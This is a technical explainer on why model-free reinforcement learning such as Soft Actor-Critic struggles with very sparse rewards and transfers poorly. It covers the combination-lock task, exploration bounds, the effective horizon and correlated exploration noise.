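# Why model-free reinforcement learning fails under very sparse rewards, and why what it learns transfers poorly

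## Soft Actor-Critic, sparse rewards and the two kinds of failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

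A model-free method does this without learning to predict which situation comes next. It estimates how much reward tends to follow an action, or adjusts the choice of actions directly. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used example, usually called SAC.

Model-free methods such as Soft Actor-Critic do well when reward arrives often and reflects small improvements. They struggle when it comes only at the end of a long task, such as when a robot earns one point for finishing an assembly and nothing for the movements before it. Often the agent then learns nothing. Sometimes it learns the task but fails when the starting position, the goal or the surroundings change. These two failures have different causes and need different remedies, but either can produce a low test score.

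### States, returns and value estimates

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task.

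The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of rewards from the present onwards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes. It also limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks, to roughly $T$ steps when $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$.

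The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values could act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value, so much of model-free learning consists of estimating them. The simplest way is to play each episode to its end and average the returns. These estimates are noisy because each return depends on many chance events, and the agent can't update them until the episode ends.

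Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. After a single transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the TD target. In the Q-learning variant, $a'$ is the action with the highest current estimate at $s'$. The technique is called bootstrapping because the target contains the learner's own estimate of later rewards. The n-step return is a compromise between the two approaches, which adds up $n$ observed rewards and uses an estimate for the rest.

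Bootstrapping can make value spread slowly from a distant reward to earlier states. Murphy works through Q-learning in a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount of 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and every estimate starting at zero. In the first episode the agent wanders for five steps, and only the last step, into the goal, changes an estimate, from 0 to 1. The earlier updates have no effect because both the estimates and their targets are zero. Value then moves back one state per episode, with the preceding state getting a value of 0.9 in the second episode and the first state getting 0.81 in the third.

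Many model-free methods, including SAC, keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ from which they draw random batches for training. Each transition can then be used in many updates. This requires an off-policy method, which can learn from actions another policy chose, because the older transitions come from earlier versions of the agent. An on-policy method needs fresh data from its current policy. The buffer only records what happened and can't predict the result of an action the agent never tried, so it is not a model of the environment. Model-based methods fit $P$ and $R$ to the data and use the fitted versions to plan or to generate simulated experience for training.

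### One training step of Soft Actor-Critic

SAC trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy: for a given state it outputs a probability distribution over actions, typically a Gaussian with a learned mean and spread. The critic estimates the Q-function. What distinguishes SAC from earlier actor-critic methods is its objective, which rewards randomness as well as success:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\,\big]$$

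$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$. It is large when the actor spreads its choices widely. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The procedure below follows the later version of the algorithm, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018).

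The agent begins the step by sampling an action from the actor. It then observes the reward and the next state, and stores the transition in the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$.

Next comes the critic. The algorithm draws a batch of transitions from the buffer, and for each one the current actor samples a fresh action $a'$ at the next state $s'$. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a'|s')\Big)$$

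and each critic minimises its squared distance from that target:

$$J_Q(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

This is TD learning with an entropy bonus added to the value of the next state. The target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high Q-values and would otherwise learn to choose actions that a critic overestimates. Haarnoja and colleagues found that one critic was enough even for a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but two made training much faster. The bars over $\theta$ mark the target networks, slow-moving copies of the critics that keep the target from shifting with every update.

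The actor's turn follows. Its loss is

$$J_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\alpha \log \pi_\phi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\Big]$$

Minimising it moves probability towards actions with high estimated value, while the first term resists concentrating on any one of them. Put differently, the update pulls the policy towards a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. To compute the gradient, SAC writes the action as a function of the state and some random noise, then differentiates through the critic to find which way to nudge the action. (Murphy's pseudocode averages the critics at this point, where the original takes the minimum.)

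The actor's loss doesn't include the reward, so the actor learns about the task only through the critic. If the critic's estimates are the same for every action, only the entropy term changes the actor.

The last loss adjusts the temperature. The user chooses a target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, and the algorithm minimises

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[-\alpha \log \pi_\phi(a|s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\big]$$

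The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is the current entropy minus the target entropy, so gradient descent lowers the temperature when the actor is more random than the target and raises it when the actor is less random. The reward does not appear in this formula either. Finally, the target networks move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current critics, $\bar\theta_i \leftarrow \tau\theta_i + (1-\tau)\bar\theta_i$, and the cycle repeats.

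The first version of SAC had a fixed temperature and trained a separate network for state values, which later proved unnecessary. A later version adjusts the temperature automatically, because a poor setting could badly damage performance and the right setting depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and grows as the policy improves.

Soft Actor-Critic works well on tasks with frequent reward. Haarnoja and colleagues used it to train a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps. Although the robot had practised only on flat ground, it walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and went down steps with no further training. They credit the entropy term for this robustness, but the terrain tests alone cannot establish that it was the cause. The reward depended on forward speed, with penalties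 for jerky movement, so it varied from one step to the next and distinguished slightly better gaits from slightly worse ones. If the robot had instead earned a single point for reaching the far end of the room, nearly every transition in its buffer would have had a reward of zero.

### Two ways for a reward to be sparse

A reward is sparse when it is zero, or some other constant, almost everywhere and changes only on rare events such as success. Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish two kinds of sparsity in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. Rewards are spatially sparse when few actions or outcomes earn a high reward, and temporally sparse when the reward comes only after a sequence of actions, so the agent has to work out which actions mattered.

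Either can occur without the other. Guessing a six-digit code in one go is spatially sparse, but there is no delay. A board game between well-matched players has the delay without the rarity: the result comes only at the end, but wins and losses are both common. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) complains that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, and reserves "sparse" for tasks in which actions seldom influence the outcome. It adopts a measure from Arumugam and colleagues (2021), under which a task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

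$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_\pi(Z|s,a)\,\|\,P_\pi(Z|s)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

$Z$ is the return and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The expression measures how much the forecast of the return changes once we know which action the agent took. If it is close to zero for every policy in the set $\Pi$, experience under those policies carries little information about how to act. This can happen when transitions are very noisy, or when only a few states or one specific sequence of actions will reach the goal.

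Vastola and Rajan built a model in which they could vary the two forms independently. An agent in $D$-dimensional space issues $M$ velocity commands and earns most of its reward for ending up close to a target. Shrinking the target makes the reward spatially sparser, and raising $M$ spreads the responsibility over more steps. The learner is REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Let $E$ be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, in units of the effective target size (which includes the spread from the agent's own exploration). If the cost of effort is negligible, then over training time $\tau$

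$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} \propto -E\,e^{-E/2}$$

Near the target, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the error shrinks quickly. Far from the target, the factor nearly stops learning, and training time grows roughly as $e^{E_0/2}/E_0$, where $E_0$ is the initial error. By this approximation, raising the initial error from 10 to 20 multiplies training time by about 74. The typical initial error rises with the number of dimensions $D$, so learning time is exponential in $D$. It does not depend on the number of time steps $M$, because extra steps only add a later phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path.

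The result is clean, and the paper's title states it broadly, but it depends on modelling choices that favour long tasks. The agent has separate parameters for every time step and commits to all its commands in advance. Its initial policy is scaled so that extra steps do not scatter the endpoint more widely. One bad command does little harm, since only the sum of the commands matters. The model also has no bootstrapped critic. As Vastola and Rajan point out, a value function used only as a baseline would not change the average update, but SAC's critic is the actor's only source of information about reward and has to propagate value back from state to state. The result is therefore good evidence that delay alone need not prevent learning, but it leaves open how much delay harms a method like SAC.

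### The combination lock

A simple test task shows both kinds of sparsity at once. The combination lock has $H$ states in a row and two actions, say left and right. In each state one of the two is correct and moves the agent to the next state, while the other returns it to the start. The correct action in the last state opens the lock and pays a reward of 1. Everything else pays 0. (SAC normally assumes continuous actions, but a discrete version exists that sums over the possible actions instead of sampling them.)

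*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Koenig and Simmons and uses a version of it to show how Q-learning can stall. If all estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent happens to perform the entire correct sequence of actions, so getting nine actions out of ten right doesn't change them. The probability of performing the whole sequence shrinks exponentially with its length.

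The lock's details vary between papers, and some of the differences matter. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action ends the episode instead of sending the agent back. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, give a reward of −1 for every step and 0 for reaching the goal. This reward is still sparse, because it is constant until success, but it makes learning easier for an agent whose value estimates start near zero. The estimate for each action falls when the agent tries it, so untried actions end up with higher estimates and a greedy agent tries them next. A lock that gives 0 for failure doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

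Yuan and Xie used Q-learning to train two small networks on a ten-state lock of this type. The network that received the current state as input learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The other received the list of all previous actions instead, and had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps. The lock and the reward were the same for both, but the first network had only ten distinct inputs, whereas the second faced a new input for nearly every history, and little of what it learned from one carried over to the next. The difficulty of a sparse task therefore depends partly on how the agent represents it.

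Lengthening the lock by one state adds a step of delay and halves the chance that a random run of presses opens it, so spatial and temporal sparsity grow together. Two modifications separate them. Padding the lock with states in which either action advances the agent delays the reward without making it rarer. Replacing the row with a single state and $2^H$ buttons, one of them correct, keeps the reward just as rare but removes the delay. The agent should struggle in the padded lock if the problem is the distance between action and reward, and in the lock with many buttons if the problem is the difficulty of finding the reward.

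### Failing to learn and failing to transfer

So far the agent has faced one fixed environment. To study whether its behaviour transfers, researchers use a contextual MDP, a family of environments $\mathcal{M}_c$ with the same states and actions. The context $c$ identifies the environment, and the reward function, transitions and starting distribution may all depend on it. Murphy's example is a video game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent trains on some contexts and then faces others. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts the zero-shot version of the problem, in which the agent gets no further training on the new contexts.

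The changes at issue here fall into a few types, each of which has a counterpart on the lock:

| Change | Part of the MDP that differs | On the combination lock |
|---|---|---|
| New start | $\mu$ | The episode begins at the sixth state |
| New goal | $R$ | The reward sits halfway along the row |
| New layout | $P$, often with $\mu$ or $R$ | The row is longer, or its states come in another order |
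| New dynamics | $P$ | A button sticks, or left and right trade places |

It also matters whether the agent can see the context. *The Role of Diverse Replay* makes it part of the state. Murphy treats it as hidden, and so do Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. If left and right are swapped and the agent's observations don't reveal it, no policy can be right from the first press in both versions of the lock. Jiang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one policy is optimal throughout the family. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not make this assumption, and notes that for certain families it is impossible to find the best policy for each member without experience of that member.

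The standard measure of transfer is the generalisation gap, the average return on training contexts minus the average return on unseen ones:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to pairs of tasks, training a policy in one context and scoring it in another. The gap between training and test performance arguably matters as well as the test score. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a hypothetical algorithm with a better test score than its rival but a much larger gap. Someone deploying a system in a new setting might prefer the rival, because its training performance better predicts how it will perform there.

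Under sparse rewards, the gap can mislead. Jiang and colleagues note in a footnote that a random policy has no generalisation gap, and that the measure means little without good training performance. An agent that never opens a lock, in training or in testing, has a gap of zero, the same as an agent that opens every lock in both sets. The gap can also be negative. If training episodes on a ten-state lock begin at the first state and test episodes at the ninth, an agent pressing at random gets through the last two states on its first try a quarter of the time, so it will score better on the test than in training without having learned anything.

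Any report of results should therefore include training performance as well as the gap between training and test performance. An agent that opens 95% of its training locks and 10% of the unseen ones has a transfer problem, but if it opens none of either, it has a learning problem, and we can't yet judge how well its learning transfers. Jiang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their grid-world experiment by plotting how far the agent falls short of the best possible return, separately for training and test. Q-learning quickly reached the optimal training return with each of two exploration rules. When the agent then started from another corner of the same grid, only one of the rules reliably led to the optimal route.

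## Why random exploration rarely finds a distant reward

Until an agent first reaches a reward, its experience gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, so its progress depends on what its random actions happen to reach. The odds of reaching a reward this way are hard to calculate for most tasks, but the calculation for the combination lock takes only a few lines.

### The price of guessing

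Suppose the agent presses left or right with equal probability, and let $N_h$ be the average number of presses it needs to get $h$ correct ones in a row. It first has to get $h-1$ in a row, which takes $N_{h-1}$ presses on average, and then it presses once more. Half the time that press is correct. The other half, it sends the agent back to the start with the whole job still to do, which costs another $N_h$ presses:

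$$N_h = N_{h-1} + 1 + \tfrac12 N_h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_h = 2N_{h-1} + 2$$

Starting from $N_0 = 0$, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or $N_H = 2^{H+1} - 2$ for a lock with $H$ states. A ten-state lock takes 2,046 presses on average, and a twenty-state lock takes about 2.1 million. With four buttons per state instead of two, the ten-state lock takes about 1.4 million presses.

A person who recognised each state and wrote down every wrong button would make at most one mistake per state. Including the presses needed to return to that state from the start after each mistake, that person would open the ten-state lock within 65 presses and the twenty-state lock within 230. The guesser takes so long because it learns nothing from its failed attempts.

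### Epsilon-greedy exploration and bonuses for untried actions

Q-learning usually explores with the epsilon-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Until the agent first opens the lock, every estimate is zero, so an agent that breaks ties at random chooses every action at random. An agent that always breaks ties in favour of left can do far worse. If right is correct in all ten states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it presses right only 5% of the time, and ten correct presses in a row occur about once in $10^{13}$ attempts.

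The agent must keep searching after its first success because one-step Q-learning passes value back only one state at a time. Until that value reaches the start, the agent has to keep reaching the part of the lock it has learned about by chance. On the ten-state lock, this roughly doubles the total, to about 4,070 presses. A replay buffer would reduce the extra presses by letting the agent train repeatedly on the successful run, but it can't help before the first success.

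Theorists usually measure such losses as regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^\star(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big]$$

Here $V^\star(s_1)$ is the best achievable expected return from the starting state and $V^{\pi_k}(s_1)$ is the expected return of the policy in episode $k$. For epsilon-greedy Q-learning with initial estimates of zero, *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* gives a worst-case regret of at least the order of $\min(T, A^{H/2})$, where $T$ is the total number of steps and $A$ the number of actions. In the worst case, regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ until $T$ is exponential in $H$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* extends the point to any algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen. Such an algorithm has to guess all $H$ actions at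 once, so it needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes.

A modest change to Q-learning removes the exponential. The version in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* starts every estimate at $H$, the largest return possible if each step pays at most 1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. It takes no random actions at all, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. After trying an action for the $t$-th time, it updates

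$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_t\big[r + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t\big], \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

$V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest estimate at the next state, capped at $H$. The bonus $b_t$ shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, $c$ is a constant, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor.

On the lock, both buttons in a state start with the same high estimate. The wrong one leads back to states the agent has already explored, so its estimate falls. The right one leads to a state where the agent has tried almost nothing and the estimates are still high. Bootstrapping passes these high estimates back along the row, whereas it had nothing to pass back when every estimate was zero. The greedy choice in each early state therefore leads towards the part of the lock the agent has explored least.

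With $S$ states, the regret of this algorithm is at most about $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, or $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ with a more refined bonus, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter only early on. The refined bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ of the best model-based algorithms. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a later model-free algorithm, UCB-Advantage, that removes this factor and matches the theoretical optimum up to logarithmic factors. The learning rate $\eta_t$ is as important as the bonus. The more familiar choice of $1/t$ weights all past updates equally, including early ones based on far too optimistic targets, and this makes the regret bound exponential in $H$ again.

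Success on the lock depends on whether the agent keeps track of what it has already tried, so the lack of a model does not by itself explain failure. The efficient algorithm stores a table of Q-values and some counters, and never predicts a next state. An agent that fitted a model to its failed attempts would have no reward in the model to plan towards, and would be as stuck as the guesser unless it had some reason to visit unfamiliar states.

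The entropy term in soft actor-critic (SAC) favours random actions regardless of how often the agent has tried them. Adding visit counts to SAC is not straightforward, because a robot with continuous sensors almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so nearly every count would stay at one. Learned curiosity bonuses are an attempt to avoid this problem, but the guarantees for tabular methods do not automatically apply to them.

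### When simple exploration is enough

Random exploration remains the default in practice and often works well. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* leaves open how much deliberate exploration matters outside theory, and in which domains. A useful account of the problem therefore has to explain the successes of random exploration as well as its failures.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) calls exploration myopic when it perturbs the agent's current best guess without regard to how uncertain that guess is. Epsilon-greedy and adding Gaussian noise to an action are both myopic. The paper's central observation is that a myopic explorer only needs to find a better policy close to its current one, and can then repeat the process from there, so it doesn't have to stumble on the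 optimal policy directly.

The myopic exploration gap measures how easy the next improvement is to find. Let $f$ be the agent's current value function, $\pi_f$ the greedy policy that follows from it, and $\pi_{\text{ex}}$ the same policy with exploration added. For a finite table of states and actions, the gap is

$$\rho(f) = \sup_{\pi',\,c\ge1}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\Big(V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi_f}(s_1)\Big)$$

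subject to the condition that, for every state, action and time step,

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\pi_{\text{ex}}}(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_h^{\pi_f}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\pi_{\text{ex}}}(s,a)$$

where $\mu_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The first part rewards a large improvement. The constant $c$ is a penalty for improvements that exploration seldom samples: if the better policy depends on a situation that the exploring agent meets 10,000 times less often, the improvement counts for a hundredth of its size.

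Dann and colleagues prove that the agent abandons inferior value functions after about $H^2d/\rho^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\rho$ is the smallest gap among those functions and $d$ measures the complexity of the set the agent chooses from. They also construct problems on which epsilon-greedy exploration needs at least about $S/\rho^2$ episodes, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on the gap.

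Their example is a walk across a grid that takes $H = 13$ steps, with no time for detours. With a reward only at the goal, some policies have a gap of $\tfrac12(\varepsilon/A)^{13/2}$. For four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this makes $1/\rho^2$ about $3\times10^{21}$. Adding small rewards every $B$ steps along the shortest path, each worth $1/(2H)$, makes the gap larger. Any inferior policy misses at least one small reward or the goal, and changing at most $B$ actions would fix that, so the gap is at least $\tfrac{1}{2H}(\varepsilon/A)^{B/2}$. If the small rewards are three steps apart, $1/\rho^2$ falls to at most about 43 million. That is still a lot of episodes, but the exponent now depends on the distance to the next reward rather than the length of the task.

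Small intermediate rewards do not help if they lead to the wrong place. The agent soon learns to follow them, and from there the goal is as hard to find as it was without them. *ReversedQ* (2026), which presents a faster variant of Q-learning, uses a combination-lock task with the same problem. The agent's first action selects one of two rows. Opening the lock in one row gives a reward of 0.25, and opening it in the other gives a reward of 1, so an agent that settles for the first reward it finds may never find the larger one. The new variant learned in fewer episodes than its predecessor, RandomizedQ, and collected more reward.

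The environment's dynamics also affect how much experience random exploration needs. If every action leads to nearly the same distribution of next states, any policy visits roughly the same states, so random exploration needs little. On the lock, the two buttons never lead to the same state, so the agent doesn't have this advantage.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider these bounds impractical and often too loose to be informative. They took a more empirical route and looked for a property that distinguishes the benchmarks on which standard algorithms succeed. Their measure, the effective horizon, comes from a very simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. To choose the first action, GORP tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random playouts to the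 end of the episode, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the procedure for the second action, and so on. An episode of $H$ steps takes $H^2A^k m$ steps of experience to solve in this way, which equals $H^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k\,\big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of playouts GORP needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time.

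Suppose a lock has $A$ buttons and opens after $H$ correct presses in a row, and a wrong press ends the episode. After a correct first press, a random playout opens the lock with probability $1/A^{H-1}$, so GORP needs around $A^{H-1}$ playouts to identify that press as correct. The effective horizon is roughly $H$, so GORP does no better than blind search. If every correct press earned a point and a wrong press forfeited the rest, a few playouts would be enough to identify the correct press, and the effective horizon would hardly grow with $H$. Giving all the points at the end of the episode instead would leave each playout's total unchanged, and therefore the effective horizon too. Padding the lock with states in which any button works would also make each playout longer without requiring more of them. In this analysis, exploration is hard because random playouts rarely earn a reward, not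 because the reward is delayed. GORP averages complete returns and never bootstraps, though, so the analysis doesn't show how a long delay affects a critic.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built exact tables of all the states and transitions in 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some of the games, and the tables still had up to tens of millions of states each. They then ran two standard model-free algorithms on each task for five million steps: DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played randomly afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15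 of the other 51.

The effective horizon also predicted how many training steps the algorithms needed when they succeeded. Its rank correlation with that number was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. PPO's and DQN's results correlated at 0.77, so a general measure probably could not do much better. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case theoretical bound is $10^{25}$ training steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2 and both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

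This is good evidence that many benchmarks are easy because random play already reveals which actions are better. It is less direct evidence about SAC, because the tasks were all deterministic with a small, discrete set of actions, and the theory doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Computing the effective horizon also requires a full table of the environment, so a robotics engineer can't use it to predict whether training will work.

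Neither the myopic exploration gap nor the effective horizon seems to fully explain the effects of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide the agent. In the standard form, the added rewards cancel out over an episode and leave every policy's return unchanged. Dann and colleagues point out that the myopic exploration gap then can't change either, and attribute the practical benefits of shaping to its effect on whether the initial estimates are too high or too low. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and found that the effective horizon predicted the change in training time only moderately well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70.

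In some tasks, such as guessing a password, each sequence of actions leads to a different state and only one sequence is rewarded. No algorithm can do much better on these tasks than trying the sequences one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is a deterministic task that takes at least $H(\lceil A^H/2\rceil - 1)$ steps. This bound doesn't apply to the lock, because the agent returns to the same few states and can build on what it learned there.

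### Distance from the target in continuous movement

A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so counting sequences no longer makes sense. What matters is how far the arm is from where it needs to be. In the model by Vastola and Rajan, the agent's $M$ velocity commands $u_t$, each lasting a time $\Delta t$, take it to $x = \sum_t u_t\Delta t$ in $D$-dimensional space, and its return is

$$G = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_t \|u_t\|^2\Delta t \;+\; g\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2\pi}\Big)^{D/2} e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\|x-x^\star\|^2}$$

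The first term penalizes effort. The second adds a bump of reward of width $1/\sqrt\kappa$ around the target $x^\star$, so a larger $\kappa$ means a smaller rewarded region.

The agent adds random noise to each command, which scatters its endpoint around an average position $b$. If the scatter has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the agent's chance of hitting the target is proportional to

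$$p_{\text{hit}}(b) = (2\pi w^2)^{-D/2}\,e^{-\|b-x^\star\|^2/2w^2}, \qquad w^2 = \frac{1}{\kappa} + \sigma^2$$

Vastola and Rajan call this the hitting probability, though strictly it is a density. The width $w$ combines the size of the target with the spread of the agent's exploration. Apart from the effort term, the average learning update is a pull towards the target multiplied by $p_{\text{hit}}$, so it is very small when the agent rarely hits the target.

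Let $d$ be the initial distance from the target, measured in widths $w$, and $\delta$ the distance at which we stop the clock. With negligible effort costs, the learning time is

$$t_* \propto \text{Ei}\Big(\frac{d^2}{2}\Big) - \text{Ei}\Big(\frac{\delta^2}{2}\Big), \qquad \text{Ei}(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{x}\frac{e^y}{y}\,dy$$

For a final distance of 0.1 widths, the learning time is proportional to $\text{Ei}(2)-\text{Ei}(0.005)\approx4.95+4.72=9.67$ when the starting distance is 2 widths, and to $\text{Ei}(8)-\text{Ei}(0.005)\approx440.4+4.72\approx445.1$ when it is 4. Doubling the starting distance therefore makes learning about 46 times slower. Doubling it again, to 8 widths, multiplies the time by a further 5.7 billion. The effect is much weaker close to the target, where going from half a width to one width adds only about 55%.

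Extra dimensions increase the distance because the squared errors add up. An agent that is off by two widths in each of $D$ dimensions starts with $d^2 = 4D$, so each extra dimension multiplies the exponential part of the learning time by $e^2$, or about 7.4, while extra time steps have no such effect.

More exploration widens $w$ and brings the target effectively closer, but it also makes each hit less informative and lowers the peak of $p_{\text{hit}}$. In the model, it is best to match the spread of exploration to the remaining error and shrink it as the agent improves. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance. When distance is measured in widths of the target itself, moving the start from 2 to 4 makes learning about 6 times slower instead of 46. However, the ideal noise points along the line from the agent's endpoint to the target, and an agent that has never hit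 the target cannot determine that direction.

Varying the target's position is a more practical way to get the same benefit. Vastola and Rajan also let the target move from episode to episode, with visible cues about where it will be. While the agent is still learning to use the cues, its errors vary widely between episodes, so it sometimes reaches the target by chance. Learning time again becomes polynomial in the initial distance, which makes the more varied task easier than the fixed one, at least in this model.

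The model's agent chooses all its actions before moving (open-loop control) and has no learned critic, so it is uncertain how well the model predicts SAC's behaviour. The model's equations also describe only the average policy-gradient update over a very large number of episodes. This average always moves the policy slightly towards the target, but after a thousand misses, random variation may completely hide that effect in a real agent's updates. All three simplifications make learning easier for the model's agent than for a real one, so the exponential growth in learning time with distance is likely to be at least as bad in practice.

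### Independent and correlated noise in Soft Actor-Critic

How much ground an agent covers depends on the timing of its noise as well as the amount. SAC chooses its actions as

$$a_t = \tanh\big(\mu(s_t) + \sigma(s_t)\,\xi_t\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the actor and $\xi_t$ is a fresh Gaussian random number for each step and each action dimension. If the actions move a robot's gripper, an untrained SAC agent sends it on a random walk. Successive movements mostly cancel out, and after $n$ steps the typical distance from the start is only about $\sqrt n$ times the typical length of one step. Fifty steps take the gripper about seven step lengths away. Going twice as far takes four times as long.

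A simple fix is to make the noise change more slowly, so that a push to the left tends to continue for a while. Engineers describe such noise by its colour, the exponent $\beta$ that sets how quickly its power falls with frequency, $S(f)\propto f^{-\beta}$. White noise has $\beta = 0$ and no correlation between steps, pink noise has $\beta = 1$, and red noise has $\beta = 2$. At any single step, all of them have the same Gaussian distribution. Since SAC is off-policy, it can train on data collected with coloured noise without changes to the rest of the algorithm.

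López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, moved a simulated robot arm using only noise. Over 100 episodes of 50 steps, the gripper's furthest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The movements also became much smoother.

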